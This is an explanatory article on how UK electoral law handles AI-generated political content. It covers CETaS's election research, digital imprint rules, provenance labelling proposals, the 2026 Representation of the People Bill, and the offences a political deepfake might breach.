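# Gaps in UK electoral law on AI-generated political content: the analysis by CETaS

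## What CETaS studied and what it found

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Between May 2024 and November 2025 it produced five pieces of work on the use of AI to mislead voters. It began this work because of the UK general election of 4 July 2024, the country's first since anyone could generate text, images, audio and video by typing a request. CETaS found no conclusive evidence that AI had changed the result of that election or of any other it examined, but it argued that UK law left AI-made campaign material under-regulated.

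Much of the concern is about deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that show a person saying or doing things they never said or did. Some had circulated in Britain before the campaign began. TechInformed reported that fake audio clips of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, spread on X in October 2023 and that some reached 1.5 million views. In another fake recording, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, appeared to make inflammatory remarks ahead of Remembrance weekend.

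Three parts of UK law can apply to AI-generated political content. First, the Elections Act 2022 requires certain online campaign material to carry a digital imprint, which states who is responsible for publishing it. Second, two criminal offences cover some false statements. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits certain falsehoods about a candidate, and section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 prohibits knowingly sending false information with intent to cause non-trivial harm. The police and prosecutors enforce both offences. Third, two regulators have relevant powers: the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections and regulates political finance, and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

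### The five publications

CETaS released its first briefing on 29 May 2024, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024), five weeks before polling day. Sam Stockwell, a research associate at the centre, wrote it with Hughes, Swatton and Bishop. They looked for signs of AI interference in national elections from January 2023 onwards and found it in 19 of 112. *Ticking Time Bomb* (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024) makes clear that the 112 included elections still to come in 2024, so the share (about 17 per cent) is lower than it would be for elections already held. To judge whether the interference had affected results, they compared the results with what polls had suggested and found no clear sign of a difference. This comparison would catch a large upset, but it would miss a fake that moved one voter in a hundred, because polls are often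 wrong by a few points.

CETaS also sorted the threats by target. Campaign threats target voters' attitudes to candidates or issues. Information threats degrade the news until voters cannot tell what to believe. Infrastructure threats target the people and systems that run the vote, for instance with AI-written phishing emails to election officials. CETaS included a timeline of when each type was likely to appear. Around polling day, it expected false information about how, where and when to vote. After the vote, it expected premature declarations of victory and fabricated evidence of fraud.

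The second publication, in September 2024, was a threat analysis of that summer's elections in the UK, France and the European Union. CETaS researchers followed the campaigns through June and July using publicly available material. They counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign and 11 in the French and European ones combined, as Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*.

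Members of the public made most of the British fakes, Stockwell wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, and many of them said they were joking or trolling. The fakes typically made a candidate appear to say something they hadn't said. Foreign operations had less success. One with strong links to a Russian-affiliated network, known as CopyCop, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to weaken British support for military aid to Ukraine. Many of the articles still contained the instructions to the chatbot. Few readers engaged with the articles, although Russian media influencers spread some of the material to tens of thousands of users. Most of the bot accounts in the campaign used the older method of flooding posts with fake comments to make a party or policy look popular.

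The third publication, *Safeguarding Future Elections* (November 2024), by Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran, included the US presidential election and found more viral AI disinformation there than in the year's earlier votes, though still a moderate amount. CETaS also commissioned data tracking of three prominent American deepfakes to see who had spread them. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the results in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The ten most influential accounts sharing a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent US figures with right-leaning views, and none looked like a bot. A second video showed a Secret Service agent apparently smirking during an attempt on Donald Trump's life. The press helped this video spread even while reporting it as fake, and its ten most influential spreaders included three news providers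 and a fact-checking organisation.

CETaS distinguished between how widely these videos spread and their political effect. The people sharing them mostly supported the side that gained from them, and CETaS thought the videos were more likely to have hardened existing views than to have won over many undecided voters. A survey in which 48 per cent of US respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice suggests otherwise, but people are poor judges of what influenced their own vote.

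In January 2025 the Institute sent Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* to a House of Commons committee that was reviewing the general election. Its main finding was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Stockwell's explanation was that there was little of this material compared with, say, false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. Neither reason will necessarily hold in future elections. The volume can grow, and the submission singles out local and regional contests as more exposed, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

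The most recent of the five, Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (17 November 2025), covers a year with more than 100 national elections. It builds on the data from the three earlier reports but focuses on how the kinds of misuse had changed. Stockwell describes financial scams that exploit elections, attempts to alter results by keeping voters at home, and fakes sophisticated enough to slow down debunking. The conduct of some political parties was making matters worse, as were data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat.

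### Why CETaS still wanted action

CETaS made a case for action that did not depend on a changed election result. During the 2024 campaign, it saw social media users who could not tell whether election material was authentic. Some took parody for fact, while others refused to believe in real things. For example, some users decided that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, did not exist, because his profile picture looked edited with AI. The rumour was false, and Matlock received abuse over it.

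Sexual deepfakes cause a separate harm, whoever wins the election. People used AI to make pornographic fakes of women in UK politics, many of whom said the clips distressed them. Stockwell fears that fewer women will stand for office as a result. Comparing election results with polls could not detect this effect, because the women who were deterred would never appear on the ballot.

CETaS was also concerned about parties' own use of AI. In May 2024 it warned that ambiguous electoral law left room for campaigns to fabricate endorsements, and Stockwell told Parliament that campaigns had no obligation to disclose digital edits to their material. Realistic fakes once took skill and money, but now anyone from a hostile state to an ordinary voter can make them. That complicates any legal remedy, because an anonymous hobbyist is harder to find and deter than a registered party.

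### What a count of viral cases can show

CETaS found sixteen cases that surfaced, spread widely and could be confirmed as AI. This is good evidence against the fear that convincing fakes would swamp the campaign in full view of the press. A regulator can also learn from these cases what kinds of fake to expect and who makes them.

The CETaS count gives only a minimum for how much AI-made deception voters met, and how far it falls short is unknown. Researchers cannot easily see into private groups, as the Liverpool political scientist McLoughlin (2024) noted in *The threat to democracy that wasn't*. Some operations are also discovered late. Journalists at Australia's ABC News exposed a coordinated foreign network only on the campaign's final weekend, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*. Open-source counts also depend on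 somebody having written about each case, and Stockwell's British examples for Parliament came largely from BBC, Channel 4 and ABC reporting. When journalists lose interest, cases go unrecorded even if they continue to occur. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* attributes the lack of comprehensive data on deepfakes in the 2025 elections to declining news coverage.

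The count also doesn't measure how many UK voters saw or believed each item, or what else they saw that day. The difference between the 16 British cases and the 11 French and European ones may exist only because a British team notices British cases more readily.

### Was the threat overstated?

Several academics who studied the same campaign thought that even CETaS's modest assessment overstated the threat, or at least that the public alarm did. Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, cited a Turing Institute survey in which about 6 per cent of respondents recalled seeing a political deepfake, while over 90 per cent worried about how deepfakes could affect trust or opinion. Margetts, an Oxford professor who also directs the Institute's public policy programme, found the effects of the hype more worrying than those of the technology. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*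 argues more generally that cheaper fakes would not necessarily change more minds, because mass persuasion is hard, the audience worth persuading is hard to reach, and tailoring messages with AI adds little.

Southern (2024), in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'*, criticised how such clips were classified. The 2023 Starmer clip came from an account whose name and picture were jokes from *The Simpsons*. Southern judged two clips of Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, to be human impressions with no AI in the voice. A clip of the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst did use AI to move the mouth, but its soundtrack was so plainly unserious that Southern calls it a "dumbfake". A BBC correspondent had grouped such clips with real deepfakes and comic mash-ups of politicians' speeches, which Southern argues obscures what a real threat would look like.

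The objection weakens any total of "AI cases" more than it weakens claims of harm. Southern concedes that a joke can become disinformation once it reaches people who don't get it, and some news outlets at first reported the Starmer story as true. Specialists also disagree about the clips. McLoughlin, at the same university, found that most AI media in the campaign was satire and that the video fakes were poorly made scams, but classed audio of Streeting and Akehurst as convincing deepfakes. Streeting held Ilford North by 528 votes after anger over Gaza had cut the Labour vote there, and the fake audio of him was about Gaza. McLoughlin called for further study of the case but did not claim that the clip changed how people voted. The case shows that a national finding of "no effect" is weak evidence about a single marginal seat.

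### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since 2024 such content has become easier to find. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Peers were still citing the case in the House of Lords a year later, as Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster collected 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026 and together drew tens of millions of views. In Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the researchers judged 94 of the items substantively false or misleading, but found that 66 had little or no potential for specific harmful consequences. They describe the set as a snapshot, and it extends well beyond elections to health, climate and fraud.

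Surveys give much larger figures. The pollster Opinium questioned 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before that month's local and devolved elections (Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) sets out the method). Thirty per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician, according to Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*. Sixteen per cent had seen political deepfakes more than five times (Cooke, 2026). The Turing survey's figure was 6 per cent, but Eichler (2026) puts the share of voters who reported a deepfake during the 2024 campaign at around a quarter. Those two figures cover roughly the same period, so the results depend heavily on the question asked, and Opinium's higher figure may not reflect a steep rise.

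The Electoral Commission's pilot scheme for the May 2026 elections searched for audio and video that the Commission described as meant to mislead voters about the electoral process or to depict candidates falsely. An AI system went through about three million posts and flagged 147. In remarks reported by Ball (2026) in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said staff found ten of those seriously misleading and referred them to platforms or the police. In his view, none had a large effect.

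The figures of ten posts and 30 per cent of adults are compatible, because the poll asked about anything AI-made, including memes and satire, and a single popular clip can reach millions. Some respondents will also have misjudged what they saw. During the same campaign, social media users suspected that a photograph posted by the Scottish National Party's leader, John Swinney, was an AI fake, when the party had only lightened a billboard in a picture of a real event. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (Full Fact, 2026) describes that episode along with outright fabrications, including a fake street interview with supposed Reform voters and AI videos, labelled "illustrative", that a candidate in Glasgow posted of meetings with voters that never took place. Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign, however, concerned misleading bar charts on paper leaflets. On this evidence, AI-made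 political content is now common in the UK, but seriously deceptive election fakes are still rare. That is close to CETaS's view in 2024, though there is now more of both.

### Four areas of action

The November 2024 report groups its recommendations by stage, covering how false content is made, how it spreads, how people react to it, and how well society copes with it. Parliament would need to act on some proposals, including a requirement for digitally edited campaign adverts to carry provenance records (data attached to a file showing how it was edited and by whom). Many others could go ahead under existing law, including a Ministry of Justice review of whether electoral law is adequate.

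On generation, CETaS wanted government and other bodies to embed provenance records in their digital output automatically. Voters could use these records to confirm that an announcement is genuine, which helps when people dismiss real events as fake, but the records would not stop forgers. On dissemination, CETaS proposed government-coordinated benchmarks so that buyers can compare deepfake detection tools, and fuller Electoral Commission guidance for parties on using AI in campaigns.

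The American tracking data was most useful for CETaS's recommendations on engagement. Newsrooms had amplified a fake by exposing it, so CETaS asked the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates much of the British press, to revise its guidance on reporting major incidents to cover viral disinformation. One suggestion is to report a fake without linking to it. CETaS also proposed a committee of senior officials, based on a Canadian model, that would warn the public of serious disinformation during a campaign. Such a warning could sway an election, so the threshold for issuing one would have to be high.

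In its May 2024 briefing, CETaS had already asked two government bodies, the Defending Democracy Taskforce and the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, to run exercises with local election officials, media outlets and social media companies. These would simulate a deepfake of a candidate or an AI campaign to keep people from voting. CETaS also asked the Taskforce to keep a live repository of AI-generated material from recent and coming elections. This would reduce the weakness in CETaS's own counts, which depended on what others had happened to notice and publish.

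CETaS's main proposal for society at large is education. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) cites surveys showing that very few people have used resources that might help them resist disinformation. CETaS therefore wanted digital literacy and critical thinking to be compulsory in primary and secondary schools, with lessons on deepfakes, checking content and how algorithms work. Schools would take many years to reach most of the electorate. The report also calls for materials for adults, but using them would be voluntary, and most adults have not used the resources already available.

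## Labels on online campaign material

The rules on digital imprints are in Part 6 of the *Elections Act 2022*, which took effect on 1 November 2023. They first applied across the UK at the local and general elections of 2024, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). Part 6 does not distinguish between real and AI-made content, so a deepfake needs an imprint in the same circumstances as a genuine clip.

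### Which material needs an imprint

The Act applies to "electronic material", meaning text, images, speech or music in electronic form that someone makes available to the public or a section of it. The definition excludes telephone calls and SMS texts, so AI robocalls would need no imprint. Stockwell warned Parliament about robocalls in which the fake voice of a candidate or election official tells people that their polling station has closed.

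The promoter (the person who causes the material to be published) is responsible, as is anyone the promoter is acting for. A freelancer who clones a voice for a party is not the promoter if a party official decides to publish the clip.

Paid material needs an imprint if its sole or primary purpose is to influence support for a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a side in a referendum. The purpose is judged as a reasonable observer would see it, and the material need not name anyone. Material counts as paid if the promoter, or the person the promoter acts for, paid to publish it as an advert, in money or in kind. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Elections Act 2022*, the cost of making the material doesn't count. A party could therefore spend heavily on a convincing deepfake and post it for free, and it would count as organic (unpaid) material. The paid rule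 covers every publisher, including a private individual who buys a single advert.

Organic material needs an imprint only if it is published by a registered party, a candidate or future candidate, an elected office-holder, a recognised third party (a campaign group registered with the Electoral Commission), or an official campaigner in a referendum or a petition to recall an MP. The material must also relate to a particular election, referendum or petition. It need not be mainly intended to influence the vote, and attacking an opponent counts as promoting your own side.

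### What the imprint contains

An imprint gives the name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter is publishing on behalf of. If the material includes text or pictures, the imprint must appear as text within it. Material that is only sound must include a spoken imprint. If including the imprint is not reasonably practicable, the promoter can put it somewhere directly accessible from the material, such as a linked page. The imprint must be legible or audible on any device and stay with the material when other people share it unaltered.

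Party political broadcasts and journalism on news sites and apps are exempt, though adverts on those sites and apps are not. People who share a compliant item without altering it need no new imprint. Altering the item removes this exemption, but a new imprint is required only if the altered version meets the tests for paid or organic material. A prankster could replace the voice in a party's video with a clone and post the result without paying to promote it or adding an imprint, possibly with the party's own imprint still on screen.

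### Enforcement

Publishing material without a required imprint is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The Act caps the fine in Scotland and Northern Ireland but not in England and Wales. Promoters have a defence if the failure was beyond their control and they took all reasonable steps, or if they followed the official guidance. The police handle material about a particular candidate or office-holder, while the Commission handles material about parties, categories of candidates and most referendums, and can impose civil sanctions without going to court. Either could be responsible for a clip attacking a party leader who is also a candidate. According to the explanatory notes, the authorities decide such cases on the facts.

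Removing material is slow. A court can order removal only after a conviction. The Commission can issue its own takedown notice only after taking another formal step, such as imposing a penalty or serving a stop notice, and it must first give the recipient at least 14 days to object. The 2024 general election campaign lasted about six weeks, so a clip that appeared in the last fortnight could have stayed up past polling day even if the Commission had acted at once. The notice can go to the platform hosting the material as well as to the promoter. The police and the Commission can also require social media companies to supply information to help establish whether an item needed an imprint.

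### How the rules worked in July 2024

The government commissioned IFF Research to study the new rules at the general election. The resulting *Electoral Integrity Programme Evaluation* (2025) concluded that the police and the Commission had enforced the rules consistently. In practice, officials told people what was missing and asked them to add it or remove the post. Neither body opened a formal investigation or imposed a sanction. One Commission official said that people complied straight away in all but two cases.

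The Commission received a double-figure number of reports about missing imprints every day. Many came from candidates reporting one another, and many were wrong. The Commission lacked the staff to reply, so some people kept reporting material that complied with the rules. After the election, the Commission surveyed the officers who handle electoral offences in each police force. Some asked whether the rules applied to social media, which an official described as "the only thing it mainly applies to".

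Candidates were more confident. In another Commission survey, 86 per cent said they understood the requirement and 69 per cent found it easy to meet. Police and Commission staff nevertheless saw low compliance early in the campaign, which they put down to misunderstanding. Some of the misunderstanding arose because paid and organic material face different tests, and a candidate who pays Facebook to boost an ordinary post turns it into an advert.

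IFF Research drew its favourable conclusion about enforcement largely from interviews with the enforcers, and did not interview campaigners. The study gives good evidence that well-meaning campaigners will correct an imprint when told to, but almost none about what happens when a publisher refuses, because no interviewee described a case of deliberate non-compliance.

In a 2024 survey, 31 per cent of adults in Great Britain were very or fairly certain that they could identify who had promoted a piece of digital campaign material, while 39 per cent were not very or not at all certain. In Scotland, which had required digital imprints since the 2014 independence referendum, only 24 per cent were certain. There is no earlier survey to compare these figures with, so they cannot show whether the new rules helped. Voters who saw imprints that complied with the rules complained that the text was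 tiny. One older voter pointed out that the law required an imprint but "there's nothing about the facts of what they say".

### One fake clip, four publishers

That voter had identified the main gap. Suppose that during a general election campaign someone makes a short video that uses a photograph of a party leader and a clone of her voice to make her appear to admit to a secret plan to cut the state pension. The table shows what the law would require of four possible publishers of the video.

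| Publisher | Is an imprint due? | What a voter would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival party, as a paid advert | Yes | Names and addresses of the promoter and the party |
| A rival party, as an organic post | Yes | The same |
| A private individual, as an unpaid post | No | Nothing |
| An anonymous account abroad, as an unpaid post | No | Nothing |

The voter would not learn that the voice is fake in any of the four cases. The rival party's imprint would be identical if the recording were genuine. It would still be somewhat useful, because people tend to be wary of an attack when they know an opponent is behind it, and the imprint should stay on the video when supporters share it elsewhere. But the voters who most need help are those who see the clip from an individual or an anonymous account, and CETaS found that members of the public made most of the British fakes in 2024.

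If the individual or the foreign account paid to promote the clip, it would need an imprint, because the rule on paid material also applies to publishers abroad. The individual might comply once someone explained the rule. An anonymous foreign buyer would have little reason to comply, and the British police would struggle to find the buyer, let alone collect a fine.

### CETaS's proposal and the section it names

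Imprints disclose only names and addresses. In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell described them as disclosing that material is digital content produced for elections, which makes them sound more like content labels than they are. He is right, though, that campaigners have no duty to disclose digital editing. To remedy this, CETaS asked the government to amend section 54 of the Act to require that provenance records be attached to digitally edited campaign adverts.

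Section 54 is an odd place for a duty to attach provenance records, because it requires the Commission to write guidance on the imprint rules. Ministers must approve the guidance, and either House of Parliament can block it within 40 days. The police and the Commission must have regard to it, and a promoter who follows it has a defence, but it cannot create a new obligation for campaigners. An amendment to section 54 could require the Commission to advise on provenance records, but would not by itself require anyone to attach them.

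Section 41, the provision CETaS needs, bans publishing without an imprint and lists what an imprint must include. Section 41(4) lets ministers add to that list by regulations, and the explanatory notes give technological advances as one reason for the power. Ministers could probably use it to require a short statement such as "this video contains an AI-generated voice" without a new Act. Parliament would probably have to amend the section to require a provenance record, because imprint information must appear as readable text or audible speech, and a provenance record is data for software to read.

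### How provenance records work

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a camera, editing program or AI tool that supports the standard saves a file, it writes a record of what it did, for example "generated with AI" or "cropped". It then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them, and digitally signs the record and the hash. The next program to edit the file adds its own record, which refers to the earlier one.

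A viewer's software can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If both match, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. But the signer may have lied or left things out. The signer is often the company behind the software that produced the file, rather than the person who used it. CETaS wants records to show who edited an advert, so campaigns would have to sign with their own identities.

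In the pension example, a complete record on the rival party's advert could show that an AI tool had generated the voice. A voter would see this only if the platform kept and displayed the record.

### Objections to the proposal

The record attached to a file is lost when someone takes a screenshot or re-records the material, and some platforms strip it out on upload. One technical answer is a watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound itself that survives more handling. Before the May 2026 elections, Full Fact was already using SynthID, Google's watermarking system, to check images that candidates had shared. Such a check finds only content from tools that add the watermark. The law could also treat the record like the imprint, which must already stay on material that is shared unaltered, and require platforms to preserve it. CETaS's proposal to Parliament places no such duty on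 platforms. Even with such a duty, a missing record would prove little, because plenty of genuine footage has never had one.

Hostile publishers, such as those running covert foreign operations, will not comply either, and hobbyists would be outside the rule. If "campaign adverts" means paid adverts, the proposal would cover only the first of the four publishers in the table. Defenders of the proposal can fairly reply that the imprint rules also miss unpaid posts by individuals and anonymous accounts, and that disclosure rules are meant for campaigners whom the authorities can identify. Some of these campaigners use AI in ways that matter to voters, such as the Glasgow candidate who posted AI videos of meetings that never took place. A rule for parties and candidates is worth having for such cases, but it would do very little about anonymous deepfakes.

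The phrase "digitally edited" would also cover routine retouching. Stockwell explicitly includes basic editing software as well as generative AI, and campaigns crop, brighten or add captions to almost every picture they publish. A warning on all of these would soon mean nothing. A provenance record would work better than a simple label because it can distinguish a brightness adjustment from an invented voice. For example, a record could have cleared John Swinney's billboard photograph by showing how minor the edit was. This advantage disappears if platforms reduce every record to a single "edited" badge, which is likely to be all that most voters look at. It would be safer to require labels only for edits that change what a person appears to say or do, or that show an event that never happened. Someone would then have to judge borderline cases, but ordinary retouching would be exempt.

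### The Representation of the People Bill and AI labels

The government's 2026 Bill would widen the imprint rules without adding anything about AI. Campaign groups that spend too little to have to register with the Commission currently need no imprint on their organic posts. The Bill would remove this exemption, according to the government's policy paper *Imprints* (2026). The government also promises simpler enforcement and guidance that officials can update more quickly. As the Electoral Reform Society notes, Scotland has already extended its own rules to such groups in a 2025 Act. In the pension example, the Bill would require a small campaign group that posted the clip to give its name. The private individual still would not have to, so the legal distinction between a small campaign and a person with strong opinions would matter more.

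The government's 2025 strategy paper proposed that campaign material should clearly identify the party behind it, but Full Fact found no such measure in the Bill. A candidate's imprint can currently consist of a name and address that mean nothing to most voters, a weakness that a Commission official raised with IFF Research.

Two proposals for AI labels differ over who should apply them. The Electoral Commission suggested that social media platforms should require labels on AI-modified content during election periods. This could cover all four publishers in the table, if platforms could detect AI-made clips or users disclosed them. Full Fact's *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes* would instead require campaigners to add a "transparency marker" to any material that manipulates the voice, image or video of a political figure. The marker would name the promoter and the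 person and party on whose behalf the material appears, and state that the content has been digitally altered. Campaigners who failed to add it would face civil sanctions.

This marker would be a modest change to the law because much of it would repeat the existing imprint. Its trigger is narrower than CETaS's, but still not quite right. Brightening a politician's photograph might count as manipulating an image, yet the fake street interview with supposed Reform voters in 2026 would not need the marker because it showed no political figure.

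Full Fact drafted an amendment that would have required large platforms to support media literacy, with AI labels among the measures they could use. The Public Bill Office, which advises on whether amendments are in order, rejected it because the Bill does not deal with Ofcom's duties or the regulation of online services. A duty on platforms to label election deepfakes would probably meet the same objection. Labels applied by campaigners fit the Bill more easily, and two MPs, Lisa Smart and Emily Darlington, tabled new clauses on Full Fact's deepfake proposals. In April 2026, after both clauses had been tabled, Full Fact wrote that the Bill still contained nothing on AI-generated political content.

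The Commons completed its work on the Bill on 2 September and the Lords received it the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). When peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians, the government replied that there was no reliable way to identify AI content, as Mortimer reported on 1 December. The difficulty of detection is a stronger argument against making platforms find and label every fake than against making campaigners label their own, because a party that commissions a cloned voice knows it has done so.

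## Offences that a political deepfake might break

CETaS argued that Parliament wrote electoral law before these AI tools existed, and that the law is ambiguous about them. It asked the Ministry of Justice to review electoral, defamation and privacy law. Goodman (2024), a barrister writing in *Counsel* magazine, describes UK electoral law as a 19th-century design, built to regulate single constituencies and punish people after the event. The government of the day disagreed. In May 2024 the minister Viscount Camrose told the Lords that existing offences "already address" deepfakes meant to influence elections, according to Parallel Parliament's *Deepfakes* (2024). He named foreign interference, false communications and the offences in the Representation of the People Act.

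A deepfake is much more likely to fall outside the wording of these offences because of what it shows or when it appears than because of the technology used to make it.

### False statements about a candidate

Section 106 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* makes it an offence to make or publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, before or during an election, in order to affect who wins. Publishers have a defence if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to, but prosecutors need not prove that they knew it was false. A voter who reposted a deepfake might have this defence, though the person who made it hardly could.

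The offence is an "illegal practice", the less serious of the two main grades of electoral crime. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to charge. Its guidance, *Election Offences* (2019), gives the maximum penalty as a level 5 fine, which has had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015. A conviction also bars the offender from elected office for three years. Fines can be small. Press Gazette's *The law, the election and thumping voters* (2001) reports that a journalist was fined £250 for falsely claiming online that a candidate in the 1997 election was gay.

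That case shows that section 106 applied online long before deepfakes. But the section doesn't mention cloned voices or manipulated video, and Full Fact considers it unclear whether a deepfake counts as a false statement. However, during the 2024 campaign the Good Law Project, a campaign group that uses litigation, published legal advice that political deepfakes come under both section 106 and the false communications offence. The CPS replied that the criminal law applies to political deepfakes and that prosecutions could follow, but it saw no need to update its guidance.

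The Good Law Project has the better argument on the technology. Section 106 covers "any false statement of fact", whatever the medium, and anyone who passes off a forged recording as genuine is asserting that the candidate spoke those words. A defence lawyer might argue that "statement" must mean something narrower in the older Act, because Parliament was more explicit in the *National Security Act 2023*, under which a person can misrepresent something through a statement or "any other kind of conduct". That argument is weak, and a one-line amendment would rule it out. But the CPS confirmed only that a deepfake can break the law, so it remains unclear how many do.

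The word "personal" is a bigger obstacle. In *Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983*, McCafferty, Zang and Dorfman Mohajer trace how the courts have separated personal conduct from political conduct. The leading case concerns Phil Woolas, who won Oldham East and Saddleworth for Labour in 2010. His election literature claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent had courted extremists who advocated violence, and had broken a promise to live in the constituency. The High Court held that the claims about extremists attacked the opponent's personal character, and Woolas lost the seat. It treated the claim about the broken promise as political, even though it implied that the opponent was a hypocrite. False claims about a candidate's family, religion, sexual conduct or finances also count as personal, as do allegations of racism or criminal corruption.

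By that test, the fake video of a party leader admitting to a secret plan to cut the state pension would probably not break section 106. Pensions are a matter of policy, and the suggestion that she misled voters is close to the accusation of hypocrisy in the Woolas case. The fake audio of Wes Streeting in 2024 is a better candidate for prosecution. He was then standing in an election, and a court could well regard the audio as an attack on his character because it made him appear to say he did not care about Palestinians being killed. Specialists disagree about whether the voice was made by AI or an impressionist, but the distinction does not matter under section 106.

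A prosecutor would still have to find the publisher and prove that they intended to affect the vote. Many makers of the 2024 fakes said they were joking, and a court that believed them would have to acquit. Proceedings must normally start within a year of the offence, so it is now too late to charge anyone under section 106 over that campaign. The CPS guidance also makes prosecution more likely where there is clear evidence that an offence affected the result, and CETaS found no such evidence for any fake.

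Candidates have a quicker remedy than prosecution. Under section 106, a court can order someone to stop repeating a false statement, and for a temporary order the candidate needs only prima facie proof of falsity, meaning evidence that would be enough if nobody contradicted it. Such an order is of little use against an anonymous account and may not work against a platform either. McCafferty and colleagues point out that a platform could deny being a publisher, or argue that its purpose was to make money rather than affect the election.

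CETaS also finds that the courts have given no clear guidance on when a candidate is responsible for other people's falsehoods. A candidate who pays to circulate a supporter's deepfake is liable. If neither the candidate nor their election agent paid for, authorised or consented to the deepfake, the candidate keeps the seat unless an election court finds that the falsehood won them the election or materially helped them win.

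Section 106(5) creates a separate offence, with the same penalty, of knowingly publishing a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn. The distinction between personal and political does not matter here. However, the publisher must intend to get another candidate elected, so someone who only wanted to cause confusion would not be guilty.

### Undue influence

The Elections Act 2022 rewrote the offence of undue influence. The new version, in section 114A of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, took effect on 1 November 2023. It covers deceiving a person about the administration of an election in order to change how they vote, stop them voting or otherwise interfere with their free choice. An AI robocall saying that a polling station has closed would qualify, although it would not need an imprint. Undue influence is a "corrupt practice", the more serious grade of electoral offence,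 and carries a maximum penalty of one year in prison, a fine or both. Section 114A does not apply to local council elections in Scotland or Wales.

The section also counts "damaging or threatening to damage a person's reputation" as undue influence if the purpose is to make someone vote a particular way. Read literally, this would cover almost any deepfake that smears a candidate, including the pension video. But it would also cover a truthful leaflet about a candidate's fraud conviction, because the statement need not be false. The other acts listed mostly involve violence, financial loss and intimidation, so a court would probably apply the words only to pressure on voters, such as a threat to expose someone who votes the wrong way. Ministers could usefully ask any review to settle this point, because it determines whether a smear risks a fine or a prison sentence.

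### False communications

The false communications offence applies all year round. Under Part 10 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a person commits it if they send a message they know to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. The likely audience includes anyone who would foreseeably see the message, even after someone else has shared it, so it can include the politician in the clip. The offence covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not Scotland, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both, according to the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

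The difficulty is proving intent to harm, because a person who fakes a politician's speech usually wants votes, attention or a laugh. Misleading voters is not in itself psychological or physical harm, however many of them believe the clip. The offence is better suited to a fake meant to terrify someone or start a riot.

### Foreign interference

Foreign interference is the most serious of these offences, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant engaged in prohibited conduct linked to a foreign power, and either intended to cause an "interference effect" or was reckless about causing one. Interfering with how people take part in a UK election counts as such an effect. Prohibited conduct includes misrepresentation, including about who the speaker is, so a deepfake would easily qualify.

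The link to a foreign power is harder to prove. The person must be acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. A foreign hobbyist would not be guilty just for being foreign. If a state is behind a clip, as may have been true of the CopyCop network, the people responsible are likely to be in a country that will not extradite them.

### Defamation and privacy

A politician can also sue for defamation, but Mortimer notes that this is expensive and that the accounts are often anonymous. It is also slow, because the courts will not usually grant a temporary injunction against a publisher who intends to argue that the statement is true. Local Government Lawyer describes section 106 as Parliament's remedy for this problem, since a candidate can get an order under it with prima facie proof that the statement is false.

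In England and Wales, a defamation claimant must also show serious harm to their reputation. That is easy enough if the fake shows a candidate taking a bribe, but much harder if it shows the candidate announcing an unpopular policy. Privacy law mainly protects real private information, and English law gives people no general right to control the use of their face or voice. CETaS had good reason to include defamation and privacy in its proposed review, because a law limited to candidates and elections would leave most victims of deepfakes with these civil claims.

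### Three clips

The table applies the criminal offences to three real clips. The Connolly video circulated in Ireland, but the table treats it as if it had appeared during a UK parliamentary election.

| Offence | Sadiq Khan audio, November 2023 | George Freeman video, October 2025 | Catherine Connolly video, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about character or conduct | Fails on timing: the election was six months away | Fails on timing, and changing party is political | Fails: withdrawing is not a matter of personal character |
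| False statement of withdrawal | Fails: no withdrawal | Fails: he left a party, not an election | Met if the aim was to elect a rival |
| Undue influence by deception | Fails: nothing about how an election is run | Fails for the same reason | Met |
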